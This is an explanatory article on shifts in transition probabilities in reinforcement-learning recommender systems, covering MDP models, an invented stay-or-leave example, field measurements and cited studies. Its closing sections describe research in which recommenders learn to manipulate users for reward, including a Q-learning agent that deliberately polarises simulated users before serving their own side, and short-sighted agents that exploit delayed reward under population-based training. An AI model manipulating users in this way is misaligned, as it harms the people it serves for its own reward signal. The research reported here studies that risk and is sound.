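# Distribution shift in the transition probabilities of recommender systems and other sequential systems

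## What is a shift in transition probabilities?

A recommender system chooses what a user sees next, such as a film or a product. Many recommenders treat these choices as a sequence, because the item shown now affects what the user will want ten items later and whether the user will still be there. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The system learns a rule for choosing items that suits how its users behaved during training. A shift in transition probabilities occurs when that behaviour changes, so that a user in the same situation, shown the same item, becomes more or less likely to click, stay or return than users were during training. The system still follows the rule it learned, which may no longer work well.

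### The decision process behind a recommender

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward R and a discount factor γ (gamma). *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this model to an online shop. The state is the user's browsing history in chronological order. The action is the item that the system recommends, and the reward depends on whether the user skips it, clicks on it or orders it. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the system moves to state s' after action a in state s. Each pair of state and action has its own distribution over next states, as *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013) defines it, so recommending the same item to users in the same state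 can lead to different next states.

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k. Only the immediate click counts when γ is 0, while a click next week counts almost as much as a click today when γ is near 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This can be nearly true of a physical machine, but it is less plausible for people, because a user's next action depends on interests that logs don't record. *MBCAL* (2019), a method for training recommenders, therefore uses the record of past items and the user's responses in place of the unknown interests. That record has to be limited in length. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for recommendations within a single session, keeps a window of recent history, and the number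 of possible states grows exponentially with the window's length. The state in a recommender is therefore always a summary that leaves out a good deal of information about the user.

The standard model also assumes that P and R do not depend on time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists user behaviour, network traffic and the weather among the things that may break this assumption in real systems.

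### A click counts twice

In a recommender, the user's response affects both the reward and the next state, which are separate in most textbook examples. In the basic model of Zhao and colleagues, the state is the last N items that the user clicked on or ordered. If the user skips the recommended item, the state stays the same. A click sets the reward and also changes the state by adding the new item to the list and dropping the oldest.

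Suppose the probability that users in some state click on an item falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The expected reward for showing the item and the probability that the state changes both fall by 40 percent. An engineer who corrected only the reward estimates would still mispredict users' next states.

How much of this counts as a change in rewards depends partly on how the reward is defined. If the reward is a function of the state and action alone, it has fallen. If it also depends on the next state, the rule "a click earns one point" still holds, and only the transitions have changed. The reward can also fall while the transitions stay the same. In the basic model, clicks and orders enter the state in the same way, so this happens when users click as often as before but order less.

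### An invented example: a user who stays or leaves

A small made-up system avoids this complication. Its user is either engaged or gone, and it can show two items, A and B. Item B earns slightly more than A each time it is shown, but carries a slightly higher risk that the user leaves. That risk differs between two periods, such as ordinary weeks and a holiday, or the months before and after a rival service opens.

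| Item shown to an engaged user | Reward for the step | Probability of staying, period one | Probability of staying, period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The system collects the reward for each step even if the user then leaves, but it collects nothing from that user afterward. The discount factor is 0.95. In the table, only the probabilities of staying and leaving after B differ between the two periods, and the probability of leaving rises from 0.03 to 0.20. The better item to show depends on how much future reward the system loses when a user leaves.

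Published models have a similar structure. In *RecoMind*, an episode, meaning one run of the decision process from start to finish, ends when the user exits the platform. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) builds a simulated film platform from MovieLens 25M, a public dataset of film preferences. A user who picks a recommended film there has a 10 percent chance of leaving after watching it. This probability is a setting in the simulator, but the operator of a real platform would have to estimate it from logs, and it could change before the policy went live.

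### The definition, and what falls outside it

A transition shift is a difference in P(s'|s,a) between two conditions for the same state and action. In the invented example, the state is "engaged user", the action is "item B", and the two conditions are the two periods.

The requirement that the state and action be the same matters because an aggregate figure such as the departure rate depends on the system's choices and on which kinds of users turn up, as well as on how users behave. In period one, for example, switching from showing A to showing B would raise the share of users who leave at each step from 2 to 3 percent. This would not be a transition shift, because users would still respond to each item as they had before.

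*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) proposes sorting such changes by the part of the decision process that they alter. Its example is an automated vehicle that must cross a warehouse without collisions and may face hazards that were absent during training: workers and other robots in the way, a new layout, an unusual starting position, a malfunction of the vehicle, or noisy sensors. Haider and colleagues trace each hazard to one or two parts of the MDP, which gives an engineer separate problems to work on instead of the single vague problem that the environment is different. They treat detecting a change in a running system, and reacting to it, as a separate task.

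Their version of the MDP adds a distribution of starting states but has no term for what the agent observes, so noisy sensors have no slot of their own. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. They begin from a single step of interaction, in which the environment is in state s, the agent receives an observation o, takes action a, and the environment moves to s' and pays reward r. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these five quantities into five factors:

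p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s'|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s')

The last two factors leave out the observation because, under the Markov assumption, what follows depends only on s and a. The factor p(s) is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, since the transitions produce every later state. Each factor can change while the other four stay fixed. In the invented system, the five changes would look like this.

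| Factor that changes | An instance in the invented system |
|---|---|
| Starting states | More people close the app before the first item appears |
| Observation | A logging fault records some departed users as engaged |
| Policy implementation | A compressed copy of the policy rounds its scores and sometimes picks B where the original picked A |
| Transitions | The probability of staying after B falls from 0.97 to 0.80 |
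| Rewards | The margin on B shrinks, so that it earns 1.1 per step |

Observation shifts are the easiest to confuse with transition shifts, because both make the agent's forecasts wrong. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Its test environments add an unknown constant to the agent's reading of its own state. The constant differs between episodes, but the transitions and rewards are the same as in training. An agent in a maze then misjudges where it is and walks into walls. The maze itself is unchanged, so an agent that worked out the constant could correct its reading and keep using its old policy. No such correction exists when a user has actually become quicker to leave, because the transitions themselves have changed.

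Some evidence suggests that distinguishing between kinds of distribution shift is useful. Wibowo and colleagues recompute results from a public benchmark in which a simulated running robot is trained without noise and then tested with random noise of a fixed size. Noise on its observations cut its return by 84 percent, and noise on its actions cut it by 34 percent. Action noise counts as a transition shift because the same chosen action now leads to a different spread of next states. These figures do not rank the two kinds of shift because, as they point out, noise of equal size is not necessarily a disturbance of equal strength. Their own experiment provides stronger evidence. In a grid world where obstacles began to move after 250 of 400 training episodes, DQN, a standard learning algorithm, recovered almost fully, while PPO, another standard one, recovered little. When they displaced the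 observations instead, DQN's performance dropped sharply and PPO's barely fell. The grid world is a toy environment and each condition had only five runs, but the results are enough to show that a claim of robustness to distribution shift means little unless it specifies which distribution shifts.

### The gap between a log and a new policy

In reinforcement learning, "distribution shift" also commonly refers to a mismatch between the training data and the new policy's choices, and the two meanings are often confused. Recommenders often learn offline from logs that an older policy produced. The new policy then favors items that the old one rarely showed, so the logs contain little data about them.

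Wibowo and colleagues decompose a formula from this literature. The formula divides the probability of a sequence of states and actions under a learned model and one policy by its probability in the real environment under another policy. If both start from the same distribution of states, this ratio is a product over time steps of two fractions. The first is q(s'|s,a)/p(s'|s,a), the model's transition probability over the true one, and the second is the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the action. The first measures error in the model and the second measures disagreement between the policies, so either can be far from 1 even when the environment has not changed.

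In the invented example, suppose the old policy showed A in 99 of every 100 steps during period one. The log then holds few records of what users do after B, and an estimate from it might put the probability of staying at 0.90 when the truth is 0.97. A new policy trained on that estimate could be badly wrong about B, but more data from period one would fix the estimate. If the new policy is to run in period two, more data from period one won't help, because it pulls the estimate towards 0.97 and the true probability is now 0.80. Whether more data from the old period would fix the estimate is therefore a fair practical test of whether the problem is too little data or a shift in the transition probabilities.

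Policy changes and changes in user behavior often happen together. If a platform replaces its policy in the same month that its users' habits change, the resulting mismatch has two causes, and the mismatch alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### When the change happens

The two periods can stand in different relations to the life of the system. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish three.

Developers may train a policy in period one and deploy it in period two. The transition probabilities can then differ between training and deployment, even if they stay constant within each. Researchers call this a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan et al.) creates such a difference on purpose by adding noise of a known size to the transition function of a given MDP. A similar difference arises unintentionally when a policy is trained in a simulator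 whose users respond more predictably than real ones.

Alternatively, the system may already be running, and perhaps still learning, when period two begins. This is non-stationarity in the strict sense. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents it as a sequence of transition functions, where P_0 applies until time T_0, then P_1 until time T_1, and so on. Real change can also be gradual. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models this with a quantity ω that the agent does not observe and that changes the transitions as it drifts. If ω follows a noisy sine wave, for example, old conditions return, and a system that had forgotten them would have to relearn them.

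Both kinds of shift can occur together, as when a policy trained in an imperfect simulator is deployed to users whose habits keep changing. This is probably the normal situation for a commercial recommender, but it is also the hardest to study, because a drop in performance may come from the original mismatch, later drift, or both.

To learn anything, we have to assume some limit on the change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning that never stops, starts from the most general case, in which every component of the problem is a function of time, and notes that arbitrary change would give the learner no consistent signal. One common restriction is that between times t and t', a component may change by less than C·|t − t'| for some constant C. If the probability of staying after B fell steadily from 0.97 to 0.80 over 17 weeks, it would satisfy any limit above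 0.01 per week. If it fell overnight, it would not, and the piecewise form with dated switches would describe it better.

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) tries to separate three questions: what changes, how the change unfolds, and how directly the agent can observe it. The answer to the third affects whether there is a shift at all.

### A fixed process that seems to change

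Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene is different each time the agent looks, but the transition probabilities have not shifted, because the rule that moves the obstacles stays the same. A shift would require a new rule, such as moving two cells per step.

Suppose that a user's probability of staying after B is 0.97 on ordinary days and 0.80 on holidays, and that both values have been the same for years. If a system's state includes the kind of day, the system is an ordinary MDP with constant transition probabilities. If the state leaves it out, the probability of staying after B appears to be 0.97 for a few months, then 0.80, then 0.97 again. The holiday is therefore a transition shift relative to the second state. This sense of the term is the one that matters to engineers, because they must work with the state that they have.

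In practice, such a system will estimate an average. If a fraction w of its records of B come from holidays, its estimate of the probability of staying will approach 0.80w + 0.97(1 − w). If one record in ten comes from a holiday, the estimate will be about 0.95, which is not the correct probability for either kind of day. The estimate will also change whenever the share of records from holidays changes, even if people behave the same way on each kind of day.

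The Markov assumption also fails if the system cannot tell which kind of day it is, because earlier users' behavior then helps predict what the next user will do, even when that user's current state is known. Suppose a user who sees B leaves with probability 0.20 on a holiday and 0.03 on an ordinary day, and the system considers the two kinds of day equally likely. It forecasts a 0.885 chance that a user who sees B will stay. If one such user leaves, the odds that today is a holiday become 0.20 to 0.03, a probability of about 87 percent. The forecast for the next user who sees B then drops to about 0.82, although that user's recorded state is the same as the first one's.

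One can always treat the source of a change in transition probabilities as part of the state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) states this for any source of non-stationarity. Including the source in the unobserved part of the state gives a stationary process that the agent sees incompletely, called a partially observable MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats hidden state and time-varying components as complementary descriptions. Time-varying components describe the problem from the agent's side, while hidden state makes it easier to prove that a learning method converges. However, calling the cause of a change "hidden state" does not help anyone find it, and *Adaptive World Models* (2024) warns that a hidden state without any structure may make efficient adaptation harder to learn.

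### The hidden-parameter model

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) proposes a structure simple enough to use. Its motivating example is an agent that swings bats of different lengths and weights. The physics is similar for each bat but not identical, and a few numbers that the agent doesn't know account for the whole difference.

The model adds to the MDP a set Θ of possible parameter values and a probability distribution P_Θ over them. At the start of each task, the environment draws a value θ from P_Θ and keeps it fixed until the next task. The transition probabilities during the task are P(s'|s,a,θ). The agent observes s but never θ. In the invented example, Θ has two members, period one and period two, and θ affects only item B's row of the table.

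This is a partially observable MDP with two helpful restrictions. Given θ, each task is an ordinary MDP that standard methods could solve. The hidden parameter θ also stays fixed during a task, so the agent only has to estimate a constant. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the agent knows when a new task has begun (for example, that it has picked up another bat) and that the reward function is the same in every task.

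*AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to a recommender system that tries to bring users back to a short-video platform. The state contains the user's profile and browsing history. The value of θ, which is drawn at the start of each session and hidden from the learning algorithm, represents the current condition of the environment. The transitions, the rewards and the distribution of starting states all depend on θ, whereas the invented example is simpler, since only the transitions change. A holiday may change who opens the app, how they respond to a video and how soon they return, so a single hidden cause can produce three of the shifts that the factorisation keeps separate. Xue and colleagues doubt that one number could represent everything that varies in user behaviour, and they draw θ from a joint distribution over many hidden parameters.

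Other versions allow θ to change. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives θ its own transition probabilities, so it can change within an episode. In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022), θ stays constant for a random length of time and then switches without any signal to the agent. Both seem closer to a live platform than the original model, since a user's mood can change mid-session.

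*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers an agent that knows neither how the hidden state switches nor what the transition probabilities are under each of its values. Different hidden processes can then generate exactly the same distribution of observable data, so no method of estimation can recover the hidden state in every case. In the invented example, if a fair coin flip decided at every step whether θ was period one or period two, users would stay after B with a probability of 0.885 each time, and the records would be indistinguishable from those of a platform with no hidden parameter and a constant 0.885. The ambiguity is harmless here because both accounts give the same forecast for the next user. When θ persists for days or weeks, the forecasts differ and knowing θ becomes useful. A platform usually gets no notice that its users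 have changed, unlike the bat-swinging agent, which knows when it has a new bat.

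## Do transition probabilities change in live recommender systems?

User behaviour on live platforms clearly changes over time, but it is harder to establish whether the transition probabilities change. A direct test would take users in the same recorded state, show them the same item on two dates, and compare the states they move to. None of the published measurements below does exactly this, so the evidence for transition shifts is indirect. The evidence is fairly good for differences between days of the week, and weaker for the common claim that each person's tastes are always drifting.

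### Clicks, comments and returns on a short-video platform

Xue and colleagues took the most detailed field measurements, on the short-video platform where they later tried AURO, their method for improving retention. Their data cover 27,285 users, 7,551 videos and 1,186,059 samples. They kept only interactions from the beginning of a session, to limit the influence of what the user had just watched. They compared how often users gave each response on different dates in a month and at different hours of the day.

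The probability that a user came back the next day rose from about 70 percent one week to about 81 percent the next. Follows were about twice as frequent on day 5 as on day 9. Comments were three times as frequent at 8 a.m. as at 3 or 5 a.m.

Xue and colleagues also give a normalised standard deviation for each response, which is the standard deviation of its rate divided by the average rate. The value for clicks is 0.049, so the click rate was typically about 5 percent above or below its average. Some of this spread would appear even if users never changed. If n events fall at random over k equally busy periods, the count per period has a relative standard deviation of about √(k/n). The last column of the table gives this value for 24 hourly periods.

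| Response | Number | Share of samples | Normalised deviation | Deviation expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 208,934 | 17.61% | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| Like | 5,691 | 0.480% | 0.116 | 0.06 |
| Follow | 310 | 0.026% | 0.286 | 0.28 |
| Comment | 411 | 0.035% | 0.418 | 0.24 |
| Hate | 1,351 | 0.114% | 0.334 | 0.13 |

The deviation for follows is almost exactly what chance would produce. Grouping the data by 30 dates instead of 24 hours would raise the deviation expected by chance to about 0.31, so the conclusion holds whichever grouping produced the published number. A month with 310 follows has about ten a day, and some day would very likely have at least twice as many as another.

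The rates of comments and hates vary more from hour to hour than chance predicts, but the calculation underestimates chance variation because it assumes that all hours are equally busy and that events are independent. Fewer people presumably watch at 3 a.m., so the rate for that hour may come from a handful of comments, and one user can post several of them.

Clicks are the best-measured response and the steadiest. Their deviation is far beyond chance but small in practical terms, much smaller than the 40 percent fall in the previous section's click example. Next-day return changed by eleven percentage points, which is large and hard to attribute to chance. Even if only a fifth of the 27,285 users counted towards each weekly figure, sampling error would rarely move it by more than about one percentage point.

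### What a changing audience could explain

The platform's users may have differed from one week to the next. Suppose the invented system has regulars, who always stay after item B, and newcomers, who stay with probability 0.70. When newcomers make up a tenth of the audience, the overall probability of staying is 0.97. If an advertising campaign raises their share to two thirds, the overall probability falls to 0.80, although neither group's behavior has changed.

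As in the holiday example, this is a transition shift only if the state leaves out the cause, which here is whether a user is new. AURO's state includes the user's profile and browsing history, which should capture part of the difference between new and existing users. But the published figures average over all users, so we can't tell from them how much of the change remains among users with the same profile and history.

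The measurements don't hold the action fixed either. Looking only at the start of a session removes the effect of earlier videos in that session, but the platform still chose the first videos users saw, and it may have chosen differently at 8 a.m. than at 3 a.m.

In Xue and colleagues' model, the time until a user returns determines the reward at the end of the session, so their most convincing measurement is evidence of a reward shift. It would be evidence of a transition shift in a model that followed users across sessions and treated "came back the next day" as a state. Clicks and likes are more direct evidence about transitions within a session, because they enter the browsing history.

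### Weekdays, weekends and later months

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, come closer to holding the action fixed. They use KuaiRec, a public dataset of logs from the video app Kuaishou from July 5 to September 5, 2020. They measure the watch ratio, which is the time a user spends on a video divided by the video's length. To check whether behaviour changed, they computed the value of a policy that picks uniformly at random among 100 videos. This policy is the same every day, so a change in its value can't come from a recommender that has learned to choose better.

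The value was relatively high on Sundays and low on Mondays in both months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the mix of users may differ between the two days, and the watch ratio is a reward, not a transition probability, because the model has no sequence of states. Still, if people watch the same videos for longer on Sundays, their histories will develop differently on Sundays in any system that records how much they watched.

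Xue and colleagues found hardly any clear pattern across dates or hours, which seems to conflict with this result. The findings may differ because they rely on different signals. Every view has a watch ratio, but fewer than one sample in a thousand contains a comment or a follow, and a weekly rhythm is easy to miss in data that sparse. The platform averaged 25 million daily active users during AURO's live trial, so its operator could repeat the measurements on a far larger sample.

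Other studies often assume a difference between weekdays and weekends. In *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use weekday interactions as the familiar condition and weekend interactions as the shifted one for food orders on Meituan, books on Amazon and games on Steam. They state that users' consumption levels on Meituan and Amazon differ at weekends, and argue that Steam users have more leisure then. The split is a reasonable way to build a test, but it does not measure how much any user changes. A model's poor score on weekend data could also reflect different customers or different goods.

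*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) reports that the average score of a Reddit post follows daily and weekly cycles. These cycles raise a similar difficulty, because a post's score depends on how many people are online to see it as well as on how each of them responds. Scores could therefore rise in the evening even if transition probabilities stayed constant.

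Some evidence for slower change comes from models that become less accurate as their training data age. In *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two next-item prediction models, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, on film ratings from MovieLens-1M and purchases from Amazon Prime Pantry. They split the test period into four consecutive parts and scored the models on each with NDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher the correct item ranks in a list of ten. Accuracy was lower in the later parts.

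Zhang and colleagues attribute the frozen model's loss of accuracy over time to changing interests. This is plausible, but their result does not isolate the cause. Later parts of a log may also contain more items and users that the model knows little about, and it would do worse on those even if every established user behaved as before.

### Following the same people

Studies that follow the same people avoid the problem of a changing audience. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated those six again.

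Of 470 experiences that had taken place or were under way, 17.5 percent came with a large change (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9 percent). Li and colleagues define a large change as a move of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The percentage depends heavily on the point threshold, rising to 45.7 percent with a threshold of two points and falling to 6.6 percent with a threshold of four.

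These figures show that the same person can report quite different preferences two weeks apart. They are weaker evidence that the experience caused the change, because the main estimate leaves out experiences that participants delayed or cancelled, so there is no comparison with how far ratings move when nothing happens. People also don't answer a seven-point question exactly the same way twice. The participants were nearly all under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Most importantly for a recommender, participants reported what they liked, and a change in stated liking need not produce an equal change in clicks or departures.

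Behavioural records avoid that last problem. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) collected viewing histories from 100 TikTok users and used a video model to sort the videos into 100 topics. On a single day, a user's top five topics took up about 50 percent of their viewing time. Over roughly six months, the top five took up only 22 percent, because the top topics changed from day to day.

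Part of that gap would appear even if users' interests stayed constant. Users saw an average of 332 videos a day across about 52 topics, or about six per topic, so the top topics would vary from day to day by chance. TikTok's recommendations also changed over the same months, and people can only watch what the app offers them. Because the data reflect both users' behavior and the recommender's, we can't tell from them whether a user shown the same video in the same state would have responded differently.

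There is also evidence of stability. *Trait, Not State* (2026) follows people who highlight passages in what they read online. It argues that a reader's identity, meaning whatever in their history distinguishes their behaviour from that of a similar reader, survives gaps of several years. The strictest sample included only people with at least 12 months of records and activity in at least eight of those months. This favours people who kept using the service and leaves out those whose interests moved elsewhere.

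Findings on music listening are similar. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) compared matched listeners who had or had not moved to another US state, and found that tastes were fairly robust, though they reflected where people used to live. Listeners also favored music released when they were between 10 and 20 years old. In contrast, *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (2025) cites research on eight years of data from the music service Last.fm, in which tastes changed over time, and a study of Snapchat users, whose readiness to explore varied within a day.

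These findings are compatible, because two readers can remain distinguishable for years while both click less during a holiday. A transition probability depends on a person's circumstances as well as their lasting taste, and circumstances can change by the hour. For a recommender with a long history of its users, these temporary changes may well matter more than slow changes in taste, although none of these studies compares the two directly.

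### Outside causes, and which of them a system can foresee

Recommenders can change how users behave, but many causes of change lie outside the recommender. These causes differ in how quickly they act and whether they repeat, which affects what an engineer could add to the state.

| Cause | Speed and regularity | What the operator can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day and day of the week | Hours to days, on a fixed cycle | The time itself |
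| Season and public holidays | Days to months, mostly on a yearly cycle | The date, though the effect takes years of records to estimate |
| Promotions | Sudden, on dates that someone chooses | Its own schedule, but rarely a rival's |
| New items | Continual, with occasional bursts | The item's description, but not its reception |
| New users | Gradual, or sudden after a campaign | The age of the account, but little about tastes |
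| Changes elsewhere in the product | Sudden and irregular | The release date, but not the full effect |
| News | Sudden and mostly irregular | Usually nothing, apart from scheduled events |
| Events in a user's life | Irregular, and different for each user | Usually nothing |

Giving a recommender the hour as a feature can fail to account for changes over the day, even though these look like the easiest changes to handle. *Long-Term Interest Clock* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Douyin Music, a streaming app whose recommender trains continuously on incoming data. At any moment, all the new training examples carry the same hour, so the model adapts to that hour and loses what it had learned about the others. In a test on logged data, adding the hour as a plain feature slightly reduced AUC, from 0.6643 to 0.6631. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a track the user finished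 above one they did not.

Zhu and colleagues instead searched up to a year of each user's history for past behaviour similar to the candidate track and close to the current time of day. AUC rose to 0.6720. In a live experiment lasting more than a month, users' active days increased by 0.122 percent, with a margin of error of 0.052 percentage points. They describe this as large for the app, where a typical improvement is about 0.05 percent. Some of the gain may come from using a longer history rather than from matching the time of day.

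A calendar feature also requires past data from the same part of the calendar. Shimizu and colleagues make this a formal condition of their method, which estimates a policy's future value by giving weight to past records that share a time feature with the target date. One month of logs is enough to compare Sundays with Mondays, but not summer with winter. Finer features make the records in each group more alike but leave fewer records per group. The finest feature they consider combines the day of the week with the hour, which makes 168 groups. The 310 follows in Xue and colleagues' sample would average fewer than two per group.

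Their experiment on KuaiRec suggests, though not conclusively, that using the day of the week helps. They trained policies on the first month of data and estimated the policies' value on the second. With the day of the week as its time feature, their method averaged a watch ratio of 1.60, against 1.48 for the best method that ignored time. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.56 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be noise.

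A platform can foresee the promotions it runs itself. Xue and colleagues give the example of a shopping app, where a promotion may make people more likely to interact with the products the app recommends. The operator can add "promotion running" to the state before the first customer sees the promotion. Xue and colleagues' other example is a news app that stock traders use more when there is major financial news. The operator can add the publication date of a company's results to the state in advance, but can't do the same for a sudden bankruptcy.

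Adding an item to the catalogue gives the system a new action without changing the transition probabilities of the old ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists a changing set of offers separately from non-stationarity. New items can still affect the old probabilities, since a user who has just found a better film elsewhere in the catalogue may be less willing to accept an old one. An item can also change while its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues describe a restaurant that serves fresh vegetables in spring and hot pot in winter. A system that records the action only as "recommend this restaurant" will observe a transition shift, which it could avoid by including the current menu in the action's description.

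A product's operator knows when other parts of the product change, but those changes are easily left out of the data. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025), which examines records from the book site Goodreads from 2007 to 2017, reports that the site relied entirely on recommendations between friends for its first several years. Training on the whole decade without marking such changes mixes users of what were in effect different products. In AURO's live trial, Xue and colleagues noted that other parts of the platform could influence retention, and used return rates averaged over seven days as their main measure because the daily signal was noisy.

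An operator can also know that a cause is present without knowing its effect. Suppose the second period in the invented example begins when a rival service opens. The operator may learn the opening date months ahead and add it to the state. But if no rival has opened before, the operator cannot predict from the logs that the probability of staying after B will fall to 0.80 rather than 0.90.

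## Can a recommender change its users' transitions?

Holidays, promotions and rival services change how users behave. A recommender can also change their behavior, since what it shows them today may affect how they respond next month. In either case, whether the change is a transition shift depends on what the state includes.

Every recommender moves its users between states, but this alone doesn't change the transition probabilities. In the invented example, a user who leaves after seeing B moves from "engaged" to "gone", and the probability of that move stays the same. The probability does change if people who have seen B many times become more likely to leave when they see it again.

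### Two ways of counting the same change

Suppose every engaged user is either fresh or weary. After seeing B, fresh users stay with probability 0.97 and weary users with probability 0.80. Seeing B repeatedly makes fresh users weary. If the state records weariness, the system has three states (fresh, weary and gone) with constant transition probabilities. Showing a lot of B then moves users from one state to another, but the transition probabilities do not shift.

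If the state records only that a user is "engaged", the probability of staying after B is an average over fresh and weary users, and it falls as the recommender shows more B. Suppose the weary share of engaged users equals x, the share of B among the items shown. The probability is then 0.97(1 − x) + 0.80x = 0.97 − 0.17x. An engineer using this state will observe a shift in the transition probabilities that the recommender caused.

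Published models differ in the same way. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives each user an internal state that includes their preferences and that the recommender can't observe. This state changes according to fixed probabilities that depend on the items shown, so a user's preferences can change while the transition probabilities stay the same. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) instead treats preferences as a hidden parameter of the transition probabilities, not as part of the state. The system's own actions can alter this parameter, whereas they can't alter the hidden parameter in AURO.

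Kasirzadeh and Evans defend their choice with a thought experiment about two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

Both descriptions are valid, as they would be for any hidden cause, but the one that leaves out preferences is closer to an operator's situation, because logs record clicks, not preferences.

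### Why changing users can pay

A system that maximises reward over a long horizon can gain by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong preferences produce more engagement than mild ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar incentive for a system judged on how well it predicts clicks. Such a system can become more accurate without getting better at prediction, if its users become more predictable or the unpredictable ones leave.

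Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" when a recommender influences users' preferences as a means to more reward. Tampering is learnable if recommendations can affect preferences and some such effect would raise the expected reward. A trained policy exploits it if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected preferences. This definition doesn't require the algorithm to have any intent, but nobody can check it directly on a real platform, because that would mean repeating the training with users whose preferences don't respond to recommendations.

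They could check for the behaviour in a simulation. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two kinds. Following research on polarisation, they programmed users to favour their own side more whenever they see a post from the opposing side, up to a click probability of 0.75.

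Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 expected clicks from this user. If ten right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit, showing those first would earn 1 click, and the 20 left-wing posts that followed would earn 15, for a total of 16. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, found a plan of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning their preferences, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing mostly left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of post. The polarisation rule did not affect the centrist user, who received posts that matched their initial preferences.

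A much simpler policy got about as much reward. It chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the system could have had similar rewards without tampering. This is only partly right, because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also polarises its users to some extent. The simulation does show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find a manipulative strategy if the environment contains one that increases its reward. However, the algorithm was trained on only five simulated users, and the designers had deliberately made the manipulation possible.

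### Shortening the horizon

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 should remove a recommender's incentive to change its users, because the system then counts only the immediate click. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a deliberately tiny environment where an agent chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. With γ at 0 the agent should always defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did.

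They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Cooperating agents collected the delayed points, so they were more likely to be copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating even though γ was still 0. A company that runs many short-sighted recommenders and keeps the ones with the best monthly figures would have a similar outer loop, perhaps without thinking of it as training.

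The problem can arise without an outer loop. Q-learning agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0 learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues chose to make this possible.

Their second environment is a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raises that user type's interest in its topic, and users come back more often if they are interested in what they see. These effects occur under any recommender, so the experiment measures only how much the outer loop adds to them. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of user types visiting the site changed faster. Only the change in interests is a transition shift, because the change in visitors is closer to the earlier example of newcomers and regulars. The extra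 shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating agents through parallel copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This mostly worked in the tiny environment but failed on the news site, perhaps because the copies had diverged and each now needed different recommendations.

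### Measuring and penalising the change

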